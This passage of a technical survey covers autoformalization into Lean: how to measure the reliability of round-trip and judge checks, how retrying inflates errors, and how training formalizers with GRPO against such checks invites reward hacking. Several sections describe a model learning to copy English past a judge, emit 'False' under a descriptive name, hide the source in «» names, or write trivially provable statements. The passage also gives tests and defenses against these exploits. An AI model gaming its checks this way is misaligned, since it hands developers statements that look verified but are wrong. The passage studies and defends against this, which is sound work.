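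The sample of rejected statements makes it possible to calculate recall and specificity for the real formalizer. Let A and R be the numbers of statements the check accepted and rejected, w the share of accepted statements that are wrong, and g the share of rejected statements that are faithful. Then

recall = A(1 − w) / (A(1 − w) + Rg)

specificity = R(1 − g) / (R(1 − g) + Aw).

For the GPT-5.2 agent that Zhang and colleagues audited, A is 131, R is 67, w is 3/70 and g is 13/67. Recall and specificity are both about 91%. Without the second sample, a developer would know that 4% of the accepted statements were wrong, but not that the check had also rejected about one faithful statement in eleven.

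## Retrying until the check passes

If a candidate fails the check, a pipeline can keep asking the formalizer for another until one passes. Retrying helps with problems that the formalizer translates correctly only occasionally, but it also gives wrong statements more chances to pass. If all N candidates for a problem are wrong and the check's results are independent, a check with specificity s rejects them all with probability s^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

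Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, measured the recall and specificity of a direct judge run on three models. For recall, they used the human-written formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. For specificity, they had a model spoil such statements by adding, removing or changing conditions or conclusions. The last column below is the specificity raised to the eighth power.

| Judge | Benchmark | Recall | Specificity | Chance of rejecting eight wrong candidates |
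|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | miniF2F | 87.29% | 92.22% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ProofNet | 78.59% | 79.68% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | miniF2F | 88.52% | 98.57% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ProofNet | 76.82% | 93.53% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | miniF2F | 84.22% | 97.95% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | ProofNet | 72.51% | 90.84% | 46% |

Huang and colleagues warn that specificity can drop to 52.31% on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet with eight samples. These figures match the eighth powers of the Qwen judge's specificities to the last digit, so they were calculated, not measured, on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent across samples.

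Their remedy is to let the formalizer retry against Lean without limit, but to send the judge only the first candidate that compiles for each problem. Retrying against the judge as well would require a very high specificity. To keep the chance of accepting any of eight wrong candidates below 5%, a judge needs a specificity of 99.4%, which none in the table reaches. For 128 candidates, the number allowed in Herald's evaluation, it needs 99.96%.

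### How hard problems fill up with errors

Retrying does not change the precision on any single problem. With r and s as before, and p now the share of faithful candidates for one problem, the check accepts a candidate with probability t = pr + (1 − p)(1 − s). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a pipeline draws N independent candidates and keeps a random accepted one, it ends up with a faithful statement with probability

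(pr / t) · (1 − (1 − t)^N).

Raising N increases the second factor, the chance that the check accepts at least one candidate, but doesn't change the first factor, the precision. Keeping the first accepted candidate gives the same result.

Retrying lowers the precision of the whole dataset by changing which problems enter it. Suppose 60% of candidates are faithful on 500 easy problems and 2% are faithful on 500 hard ones. The check accepts 80% of faithful candidates and 7% of unfaithful ones, and the pipeline stops at the first accepted candidate on each problem.

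| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted statement | Wrong statements | Precision | Precision of statements accepted on the last attempt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 296 | 48 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 620 | 147 | 76% | 55% |
| 8 | 752 | 233 | 69% | 24% |
| 16 | 878 | 334 | 62% | 19% |
| 64 | 998 | 432 | 57% | 19% |

After eight attempts, nearly every easy problem has an accepted statement, and about 94% of those statements are faithful. After that, almost all the new statements come from hard problems, where only 19% of accepted candidates are faithful. After 64 attempts, almost every problem has an accepted statement, so the pass rate looks excellent.

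Real models show this kind of split between easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured rates for each problem imply only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect on written solutions to mathematics problems, not on formal statements. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group a response came from. They rejected 28% of the responses to problems with a pass in the first two attempts, 35% where the first pass came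 on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. (The study left out problems whose first two responses both passed, so the error rate on easy problems was probably below 28%.)

### When the candidates resemble each other

The calculations above assume that verdicts on the same problem are independent. In practice, a formalizer tends to repeat its mistakes, and a judge that has accepted a mistake once will probably accept it again. For a given average specificity, retrying is therefore less harmful than s^N implies. If the formalizer writes the same wrong statement every time and the judge always gives it the same verdict, 64 attempts are no riskier than one.

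For a milder case, suppose all the candidates are wrong and the judge accepts 52% of them on one problem in ten and 2% on the others, an average of 7%. After eight attempts, the judge has accepted a wrong statement for 23% of the problems, compared with 44% if the rate were 7% on every problem. After 64 attempts, the figures are 75% and 99%.

In *FMC*, the olympiad dataset by Xie and colleagues, retrying raised the pass rate on 57 problems without geometry from 59.65% (34 problems) with one sample per problem to 91.22% (52 problems) with five. The paper doesn't report how many of the additional statements were faithful. In the earlier audit, this check rejected only half of the wrong statements (50% specificity). At that rate, if the verdicts were independent, a formalizer that wrote only wrong statements would still pass on 97% of problems after five compiling attempts.

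But the verdicts were not independent. In another run with five samples, 46 of the 57 problems passed in the first round. The formalizer then tried the other 11 again, without being told what was wrong, and none passed.

### Sending the judge's objection back

A *feedback loop* gives the formalizer its rejected statement and the judge's reasons, then prompts it for a new version. In the matching *FMC* run with feedback, 44 problems passed in the first round, and 8 of the other 13 passed in the second. On the full dataset, feedback added 291 problems to the 3,631 that had already passed. The feedback helped more statements pass, but DeepSeek-R1 both wrote it and judged the revisions, so these counts can't show whether the revisions corrected the meaning or only passed the check.

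Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, trained a formalizer, ATF, to call the Lean compiler and a direct judge while it works and to revise its statement until both accept. The judge accepts a statement only if two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, both approve it. Guo and colleagues compared ATF with Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B, which doesn't use the judge. The table shows the share of problems with a faithful statement, first according to that judge and then according to a majority of three experts.

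| | FormalMath-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ATF, according to the judge | 94.5% | 89.8% | 65.4% |
| Goedel, according to the judge | 85.4% | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| ATF's lead, in points | 9.1 | 10.1 | 29.1 |
| ATF, according to the experts | 95% | 85% | 49% |
| Goedel, according to the experts | 92% | 81% | 22% |
| ATF's lead, in points | 3 | 4 | 27 |

On the first two benchmarks, more than half of ATF's lead disappears when people do the scoring. Some of the gain may have come from fitting the judge, but with 100 problems per benchmark, chance could also explain a change of that size. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, most of the lead remains under human scoring, because the judge overrated both formalizers by similar amounts, including the one that had never received the judge's feedback.

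Some of the CombiBench gain comes from Lean's error messages, not the judge. In the experts' sample, 90% of ATF's statements compiled, compared with 60% of Goedel's. Among those that compiled, 54% of ATF's and 37% of Goedel's were faithful. The experts could see the judge's verdicts and explanations, which may have biased their labels toward the judge's.

To test what the judge adds, Guo and colleagues removed it from the loop, and ATF's CombiBench score fell from 65.4% to 41.7%. But the same judge was also used to compute the scores, so the version that revised its output until it passed this judge was bound to score higher.

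*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) gives stronger evidence of genuine repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote each statement and revised it up to five times, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. People then labelled a sample of first drafts and final versions. The share of correct formalizations rose from 52% to 60% on ProofNet and from 60% to 76% on miniF2F, and no correct draft on either benchmark became wrong. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences formalized in Isabelle, the loop fixed 16% of the problems and broke 8%. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each sample was probably only about 25 problems. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) also reports improvement in human evaluations over six rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds.

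Xu and colleagues also prove that their loop can break a correct draft only if a check first rejects it by mistake. Low recall therefore sends good statements for unnecessary repair in a feedback loop, whereas an ordinary filter would just discard them. On ProofNet, some check rejected a correct first draft for 16% of the sampled problems. Fixing Lean errors can also change a statement's meaning. Xu and colleagues traced five cases in which revision made a faithful Lean statement unfaithful. The loop kept three of these revisions because they brought the statement closer to compiling. In two of those three, the judge had flagged a new problem, but the loop's rules gave priority to compilation. A loop should therefore rerun the meaning check after every compiler fix and reject the fix if the check finds a new error.

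### Setting limits on retries

**Attempts should be capped**, and the right cap depends on the precision of the statements accepted on the last attempt, not on the average precision. If a wrong statement does c times as much harm as a faithful one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while that precision is above c / (1 + c). In the mixed example, this allows four attempts if c is 1 and only one if c is 4. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports similarly low limits for generated code. At a cost-benefit ratio of 4, the best number of samples was at most five for all four models tested, even with free computing. In Rao and colleagues' training experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of samples from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 21.7 to 20.7.

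Recording the attempt number and the rejected candidates lets developers drop late acceptances without rebuilding the dataset if the check turns out to be weaker than expected. When the number of samples is fixed, judging them all and counting how many pass can work better than accepting the first pass. In the mixed example, requiring at least 4 of 16 candidates to pass keeps 516 problems with a precision of about 92%, while accepting the first pass within 16 attempts keeps 878 with a precision of 62%. The count is less useful if the formalizer keeps repeating one mistake that the judge accepts.

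A fresh judge outside the loop should recheck accepted statements. If it rejects a statement, the pipeline should drop the problem or send it to a person. Adding the new judge to the loop can increase errors, because the judge may reject a faithful statement and the loop may then accept a later, wrong one. Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed sequence of candidates, an additional check can increase the share of problems with a wrong accepted statement by up to the share of problems whose faithful statement the check rejects.

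Like the back-translator, the fresh judge should come from a different model family. ATF's two judges, both from the Qwen team, separately accepted 8.3% and 9.5% of statements with planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 0.8% of these statements, but the measured figure was 5.8%. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote can even lower precision, because it amplifies errors that most judges share. Iyengar shows that, with many samples, precision falls when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, as it did for real judges on MATH-500.

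Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges fine-tuned on the output of older models are less accurate on the output of newer ones. Developers should therefore measure a judge's recall and specificity again whenever they change the formalizer.

A random sample of the whole dataset may contain too few late acceptances to reveal a problem with them. It is better to sample each range of attempt numbers separately, then weight the results by the size of each range. Rao and colleagues' results suggest that people should do the audit. In the group accepted after the most attempts, the mathematicians rejected 49% of responses, while two model judges rejected only 24.4% and 12.6%.

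The acceptance rate can show where to start. If the check accepts a share A of the candidates at some attempt, the share that are faithful is

x = (A − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1),

and the share of accepted statements that are wrong is (1 − x)(1 − s) / A. For ATF, the judge's acceptance rate fell from 69.5% on the first attempt to 8.8% on the eighth. If it accepted 5.8% of wrong statements throughout, as it did with planted errors, about 3% of the first-attempt acceptances would be wrong if recall were perfect. On the eighth attempt, more than 60% would be wrong, whether recall was perfect or only the 60% measured on the planted-error benchmark.

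## Rewarding round-trip agreement in training

A developer can also use the check's result as a reward and train the formalizer to pass more often. This training needs source texts and a check, but no human-written Lean. It also makes the check's mistakes more harmful than they are in filtering, because the formalizer can learn to write more of the wrong statements that pass.

### From verdict to training signal

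Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's outputs with one another. One training step works as follows:

1. The formalizer writes a group of G candidate statements for one problem.
2. The check scores each candidate. The score may be 0 or 1, or a similarity between the source and the back-translation.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an *advantage*, which measures how far the candidate is above or below the group's average.
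4. An update makes candidates with positive advantages more likely and candidates with negative advantages less likely.

If the scores are r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of candidate i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm limits how far a single update can move the model. Some versions add a *KL penalty* for drifting away from the model that training started with.

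With a pass/fail check and eight candidates, the formula gives these advantages:

| Candidates that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

When all the candidates get the same score, the model learns nothing from the problem. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped problems on which 14 trial outputs all earned the same reward. One of Huang and colleagues' starting models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote Lean that compiled for only 0.2% of textbook problems. They first had to train it on 1,000 example pairs so that some candidates would pass.

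When only one candidate passes, it gets the largest advantage. This is useful if the candidate is faithful, but on hard problems it often isn't. In the previous section's example, only 2% of the candidates for hard problems were faithful, as were only 19% of the accepted ones. Most of the strongest updates on such problems would therefore reinforce unfaithful statements.

A similarity score causes a different problem, because the formula divides by the spread within the group and the size of the differences therefore has no effect. If seven candidates score 0.80 and one scores 0.82, the last one gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it alone had passed a pass/fail check. A slight difference in wording can count as much as a difference in meaning.

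### The round trip as the only reward

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) tested round-trip agreement as the sole reward. The starting model, Qwen3.5-2B, has two billion parameters. Shebzukhov first trained a formalizer and a back-translator on pairs from FineLeanCorpus, a collection of 509,000 English problems with Lean versions. Shebzukhov then froze the back-translator and used GRPO to train the formalizer on 7,700 further problems, with eight candidates for each. The reward was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the back-translation.

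| Model | Mean similarity, 700 held-out problems | Mean similarity, 660 PutnamBench problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2B, prompted with three examples | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| 2B, trained on example pairs | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| 2B, then trained with the reward | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9B, trained on example pairs | 0.585 | 0.548 |

Training with the reward raised mean round-trip similarity by 0.156 on the held-out problems and by 0.139 on PutnamBench, and both gains are far too large to be chance. But this similarity score is the reward itself, computed with the same embedding model and frozen back-translator. The results show that GRPO can increase round-trip similarity, including on new problems, but not that more of the statements are faithful or even that more of them compile, because the experiment never ran the outputs through Lean. The 2B model's lead over the 9B model is also weak evidence that it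 formalizes better, because only the 2B model was trained on this score.

Shebzukhov also measured how much probability the formalizer assigns to the corpus's own Lean statements. The loss, which is lower when that probability is higher, rose slightly from 0.680 to 0.691. This suggests the model stayed close to its starting point, as the KL penalty encourages, but it provides little evidence about whether the statements the model now writes are correct.

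Direct inspection showed that when the formalizer's output closely resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the source word for word, and the output earned a perfect reward whatever its quality as Lean. Shebzukhov reports that this happened occasionally, so it can't explain the whole gain. To explain it alone, verbatim copies would have to make up about 32% of the held-out outputs and 24% of those on PutnamBench, assuming each replaced an output with an average score. Partial copying could still account for much of the increase, since any wording preserved through the round trip raises the similarity.

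The distribution of scores also looks suspicious. On the held-out problems, training produced a large group of scores above 0.8, where there had been very few. On PutnamBench, scores rose across the whole distribution, but no such group formed. Shebzukhov suspects that the formalizer exploited repeated patterns in FineLeanCorpus and trusts the PutnamBench gain more. That is sensible, but the PutnamBench scores depend on the same back-translator, so the kinds of errors it misses go undetected there too.

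The gain shrank as problems got harder, from 0.208 at the lowest difficulty level to 0.126 at the highest tested. Shebzukhov attributes this to unreliable back-translation of the poor Lean produced for hard problems, which makes the reward noisy. GRPO would make this worse, because dividing by the spread of rewards scales up the noise too.

Shebzukhov left out the compile check to avoid the delay of running Lean, and names compiler feedback as the most important next step. The delay would probably have been small. Computing the reward already took 23.5 seconds per training step, mostly for back-translation, whereas Lean Workbook's pipeline compiled 327,870 statements in about an hour.

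### A compile check and a direct judge

Huang and colleagues started from Lean Workbook's filter but left out the back-translation. Instead, a judge compares the Lean statement, with comments removed, directly with the problem and decides whether the conditions and conclusions are exactly the same. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it compiles and the judge accepts it, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward doesn't involve a round trip, their results apply to round-trip rewards only by analogy.

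Their method, FormaRL, used just 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet, without their Lean versions. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote four candidates per problem and DeepSeek-V3 judged them. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the judge in the evaluation. The table shows the results for one attempt per problem. The last column is the share of compiling statements that the judge accepted.

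| Benchmark | | Compiles | Passes both checks | Accepted, of those that compile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| miniF2F | before | 34.22% | 22.54% | 66% |
| | after | 81.56% | 57.58% | 71% |
| ProofNet | before | 6.73% | 4.04% | 60% |
| | after | 35.58% | 26.15% | 73% |
| uproof | before | 3.7% | 2.4% | 65% |
| | after | 18.6% | 9.6% | 52% |

The ProofNet result rose from 4.04% to 26.15%, which is impressive for so little data, but the training problems included ProofNet itself. The fairer test is uproof, 1,000 problems that the team drew from 14 undergraduate textbooks and kept out of training.

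Most of the improvement is in writing valid Lean. On ProofNet, the share of statements that compile grew more than fivefold, while the judge's acceptance rate among those statements grew by only a fifth. On uproof, that acceptance rate fell. But the untrained model may have written valid Lean only for the easiest problems, so a better comparison is the same model trained on 25,200 pairs from Lean Workbook. 20.4% of its statements compiled, slightly more than for the FormaRL model, but the judge accepted only 37% of those. By this comparison, the reward improved more than just the syntax of the statements.

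### How much the manual review can show

Because a model had judged outputs in both training and evaluation, Huang and colleagues also reviewed by hand 100 outputs each from two formalizers, the FormaRL model and RAutoformalizer. RAutoformalizer had learned from 243,000 pairs and never trained against the judge.

| Formalizer | Accepted by hand | Accepted by the Qwen judge | Gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
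| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 |
| FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 |

The Qwen judge overrated both formalizers by about the same amount. If FormaRL had learned to exploit the judge's errors, the judge should have overrated it more than the other formalizer. The team therefore concluded there was no evidence of reward hacking, in which the score improves but quality does not.

The comparison is the right one, but the samples are small. Even with 100 outputs per formalizer, the 95% margin on the difference between the two gaps is about 13 points, so the review could easily have missed ten points of inflation. A share of 38.8% is also impossible with exactly 100 outputs, so the reviewers probably counted only those that compiled. If about two thirds compiled, the margin grows to around 16 points. The judge's percentages match its results on all of uproof with up to 16 attempts per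 problem, so they apparently cover different outputs from the ones people read.

The review does rule out wholesale gaming. By hand, FormaRL leads by 13.8 points, which is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Another test used different judges to score a FormaRL model built from DeepSeek-Math-7B. Its lead over RAutoformalizer on uproof was 2.4 points with Qwen as judge, 1.1 with GPT-4o and 0.3 with DeepSeek-V3. This pattern is evidence against gaming, because DeepSeek-V3 was the usual judge in training, and a formalizer that had learned to exploit its errors should do best under that judge. More likely, this model was barely better than RAutoformalizer on unfamiliar problems. On ProofNet, it led by at least nine points with every judge.

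Training against a weaker judge produced a formalizer that compiled more often but passed both checks less often. With up to 16 attempts per problem, a formalizer trained against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compiled a statement for 79.8% of uproof problems and passed both checks on 31.3%, compared with 66.7% and 33.6% for one trained against DeepSeek-V3. The judges' specificity may explain the difference. In the previous section's planted-error test, Qwen accepted about 20% of the wrong ProofNet statements and DeepSeek-V3 about 6%. These rates are also the average rewards for wrong statements that compile, so the weaker judge gives about three times as much reward for valid but unfaithful Lean.

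### What each kind of pressure favors

The clearest evidence on reward gaming comes from an ablation by Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each half of the reward removed in turn and tested it on ProofNet.

| Reward | Compiles | Judge accepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistency check only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Compile check only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% |

Without the compile check, the model quickly learned to copy English from the problem into its output. The judge accepted three quarters of these outputs, although it had instructions to reject a formal statement "in a weird format" and the pipeline had already removed comments. So a direct judge can also accept leaked text, and removing comments doesn't prevent every leak.

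Without the consistency check, the model wrote the same irrelevant statement for every problem:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The statement compiles but is impossible to prove. Its name still describes a real theorem about complex functions, so a back-translator that relied on the name could turn the statement into sensible English.

The ablation covers one model and one benchmark, but examples from other systems fit the same pattern. Optimizing for agreement with the source favors leaks, and optimizing for compilation favors trivial statements.

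The comments-only file that passed in the Herald audit shows that leaks can occur without training against the check. Gao and colleagues describe it as extremely unusual and the only such output. One such file matters little in a filter, but training can make leaks more common. If one output in 1,000 leaks, a run the size of Shebzukhov's, with 7,700 problems and eight candidates each, would produce about 60 leaks. Any leak that passed when the other candidates for the same problem failed would get the largest possible advantage.

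Rewarding proofs adds a third pressure, toward statements that are easy to prove. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to show that a sequence satisfying a certain equation is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms differ by a constant. An existing formalizer, Kimina-Autoformalizer, made two mistakes. One version added up the wrong terms, which made the theorem unprovable. The other assumed that the sequence was arithmetic, which made the proof immediate. A reward for provability would penalize the first mistake and encourage the second.

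They first trained their own formalizer with GRPO, using a compile check and a direct judge for the reward. In a second stage, they trained it on pairs of statements, one that a prover had proved and one that it had not, to prefer the proved statement. Only statements that had passed the compile check and the semantic check entered this stage, so it could favor provable statements only among those that were faithful or whose errors the semantic check had missed.

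The second stage raised the share of Gaokao problems with a passing statement on the first attempt from 45% to 50%. All four provers tested proved more Gaokao theorems from the machine's statements than from the human-written ones (18.0% against 13.7% for the team's own prover). Yu and colleagues suggest that the human versions spell out every premise in a style that is harder for the provers, and that some wrong statements may have passed the semantic check. Without labels for the proved statements, nobody can tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

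The table below shows which tests the different kinds of output can pass.

| Output | Compiles | Can match the source | Provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source copied as plain English | no | yes | no |
| The source in comments, with no theorem | yes | yes | nothing to prove |
| `False` under a descriptive name | yes | if the reader trusts the name | no |
| The right conditions and conclusions as assumptions, with `True` as the goal | yes | sometimes | yes |
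| A faithful statement | yes | usually | if the theorem is true |

The kind of statement in the fourth row is the hardest to catch because it can pass all three tests. Yu and colleagues found such statements in the output of both their own formalizer and Kimina's, and excluded them from their proving results. The next section covers machine tests for them.

The same pressure exists for programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that weak postconditions became an easy way to earn reward in Dafny training. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for contracts such as `ensures true`.

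### Rewarding the formalizer's own critiques

*ReForm* trains a formalizer to check its own work. Within one response, the model writes a Lean statement, critiques it, and revises it until it finds no fault. The final statement gets a reward of 1 if it compiles and CriticLean-14B, a direct judge built for this task, accepts it. Each critique gets a reward of 1 if a second model, Qwen3-235B, judges it accurate. Without this second reward, the model could write critiques that approve statements without checking them.

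The algorithm combines the rewards by working backward through the response. If r_t is the reward for the critique in round t, the value of that round is

G_t = clip(r_t + γG_{t+1}, 0, 1).

Here γ is a discount of at most 1, the value after the last round is the reward for the final statement, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the last critique, the formula gives:

| | Final statement passes | Final statement fails |
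|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate critique | 1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate critique | γ | 0 |

If γ is close to 1, an inaccurate critique barely lowers the reward when the final statement passes. A wrong statement that CriticLean accepts therefore receives nearly the full reward, even if Qwen detects that the critique missed the error. The critique reward mainly trains the model to diagnose its failures and does little to prevent it from gaming the first judge.

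In the ablation, removing the critique reward made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet. It lowered the score on PutnamBench from 57.3% to 52.1% and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, from 46.7% to 40.0%, a difference of two problems. Qwen3-235B, which had also graded the critiques in training, scored these results. The team repeated the main comparison with CriticLean as the scorer, but CriticLean was the other judge used in training.

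As an independent check, human reviewers judged 86.1% of the 8B model's miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct. Qwen's rates were 87.7% and 65.6%, and CriticLean's were 92.2% and 69.4%, so CriticLean was too generous on miniF2F but matched the reviewers' rate on ProofNet. The human review is reassuring about the final model, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, which had added only about six problems to the score on each of those benchmarks. The largest gains from reinforcement learning were on PutnamBench and AIME, which the human review didn't cover.

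### Other systems and other rewards

Larger systems now include a semantic check as well. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that formalizes problems, sketches proofs and completes them. A statement enters its formalization data only if it compiles and a model judges it consistent with the source. If no candidate passes, the formalizer revises one of them using feedback from both checks. Reinforcement learning also trains LongCat-Flash-Prover to write formal statements, among other tasks.

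A developer can also use the round trip without training on it. *Improving autoformalization via cycle consistency and incremental type-checking using language-model probabilistic programs* describes a method that steers the model while it writes. The method uses Lean to rule out partial statements that have no valid completion, and it favors statements whose back-translation resembles the source. Both signals improved results on miniF2F and on a set of geometry problems. Because the model's weights don't change, the model can't learn to produce leaks, although the selection can still favor a leak when one occurs.

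Another option is to compare the generated formula with a reference formula. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) counts a statement as correct only if Lean can prove it equivalent to a human-written version, and Huang and colleagues suggest using this test as a reward. For Dafny, *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a contract that is at least as strong as a reference contract. Copied English gets no reward under either test. But both tests need a trusted formal version of every training problem, which the round trip was supposed to make unnecessary. *StepFun-Formalizer* also uses a deliberately simple search for equivalence proofs, so its test will reject some faithful statements.

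### Defenses

A candidate should have to compile before it can earn any other reward. Yu and colleagues instead added the two rewards, so a candidate that passed only one check still earned 1 out of 2. Suppose that one candidate in a group of eight is copied English that the judge wrongly accepts, and the other seven fail both checks. Adding the rewards gives that candidate an advantage of 2.65, while FormaRL's rule, which requires both checks, gives it none. The drawback of requiring both is that more groups will contain no passing candidate and so provide no training signal. A short round of ordinary training on example pairs, like the one Huang and colleagues used, can reduce this problem.

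Before the back-translator or judge reads a statement, the pipeline should remove everything that doesn't affect its meaning. That includes names as well as comments, because Lean accepts any text between the marks « and » as a name:

```
theorem example_4
    («If Im f is constant, then f is constant» : True) :
    True := by
  sorry
```

This statement has no comments and it compiles, so the neutral names recommended earlier for theorems and variables should extend to hypotheses. The pipeline should also reject quoted strings, which can carry English too, and either forbid new definitions or expand them. Lean's own parser is safer for this than a text search. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* similarly parses each proof and compares its structure with the original statement to catch proofs that change the theorem. Renaming variables will lower embedding similarity even for faithful statements, which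 is another reason to use a judge that can ignore such differences.

To test whether leaks remain, one can take outputs that earned high rewards, replace their mathematical content with `True`, keep everything else that the back-translator would see, and run the check again. If many still pass, the reward depends on something other than the formula. Back-translations that match the source word for word are also worth inspecting, as are the highest-scoring outputs in general, since Shebzukhov's echoes would appear there.

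Evaluation should use a different back-translator and judge from training, preferably from different model families. The developer can then plot both scores at every checkpoint. If the training score keeps rising while the independent score levels off, the formalizer is probably overfitting to the training check. The developer also needs to measure the judge's accuracy on fresh problems. In a study of AI agents outside formalization, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set. An automatic optimizer in the same study raised its score by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords the judge rewarded.

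Even the best current judges miss defects that a formalizer could learn to exploit during training. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on locating every mismatch between English statements and their Lean versions. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score for finding defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. A filter can reject a statement after finding a single defect, so these figures understate how well such a judge would filter. They matter more for a reward, because as the formalizer stops making the mistakes that the judge notices, statements that contain only the other mistakes still earn full reward.

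People should read a sample of outputs from every checkpoint that the developer might use. A hundred statements are enough to reveal a collapse like those in the FormaRL ablation, but if about 40% are faithful, the margin of error is around ten percentage points. Narrowing it to five takes about 370 statements. Using the same problems at each checkpoint makes changes easier to detect, and readers should not know which checkpoint each statement came from. They should also read outputs from the starting model, because a judge that was always too generous will overrate every checkpoint. A gap between the judge's ratings and the readers' that grows during training is evidence of gaming.

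## Catching vacuous, false and trivial statements by machine

A developer can find some defects from the formal statement alone. Lean can search for a contradiction in the assumptions, a disproof or a one-line proof, and a program can evaluate the statement on specific numbers or scan it for expressions that often cause errors. These tests use nothing else, so leaked wording or a back-translator that restores a missing condition from memory can't affect the results.

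For the same reason, they can't detect a true, non-trivial statement of a different theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an olympiad problem about finding f(4, 1981) for a given function f. Its Lean version in miniF2F instead states that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3. This is true and needs a real proof, so it should pass every test below. A round trip can catch it, because the back-translation contains a recurrence instead of a request for a value.

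Statements that need correcting but can still be proved can far outnumber false ones. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected more than 300 of the benchmark's Lean statements, but only 16 had been impossible to prove. Round-trip checks can also miss many errors. With 128 attempts per problem, Herald's check passed a translation for 97.5% of the test problems, while people confirmed one for only 62.7%.

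### Contradictory assumptions

The theorem with swapped remainders from the first section assumed that a number leaves remainder 7 on division by 4. To test it, the developer keeps the assumption and replaces the conclusion with `False`:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h : n % 4 = 7) : False := by
  omega
```

`omega`, Lean's procedure for whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction at once, so the theorem is vacuous.

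*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to dataset building under the name "hypothesis rejection", using its own prover to search for the proof of `False`. One rejected statement assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, which fails at z = 1. Hypothesis rejection and filtering by a model's quality scores left 712,073 statements from 869,659 initial problems, a reduction of 18%. The paper doesn't report how many each filter removed.

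Contradictory assumptions often look harmless in English. In an early CombiBench statement, the condition that N was the shortest period of an infinite word was written as an assumption that no smaller natural number was a period. This was impossible, because the natural numbers include 0 and every word repeats after a shift of 0. But a back-translation such as "no smaller number is a period" sounds right.

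Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a subtler case while formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. The function has zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so no such list can exist. The back-translation passed, every direct judge accepted the statement, and Lean accepted a complete proof. The paper's test replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

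That version needs a finished proof, while hypothesis rejection needs a prover strong enough to find the contradiction. Failing to prove `False` is therefore only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent. Hypothesis rejection must also skip theorems whose conclusion is `False`, such as a faithful statement that no integers satisfy some equation.

### False statements

The negation test tries to disprove the statement. In the earlier example, the formalizer forgot that x and y are positive, and one pair of values is enough:

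```
example : ¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, x * y = 1 → x + y ≥ 2 := by
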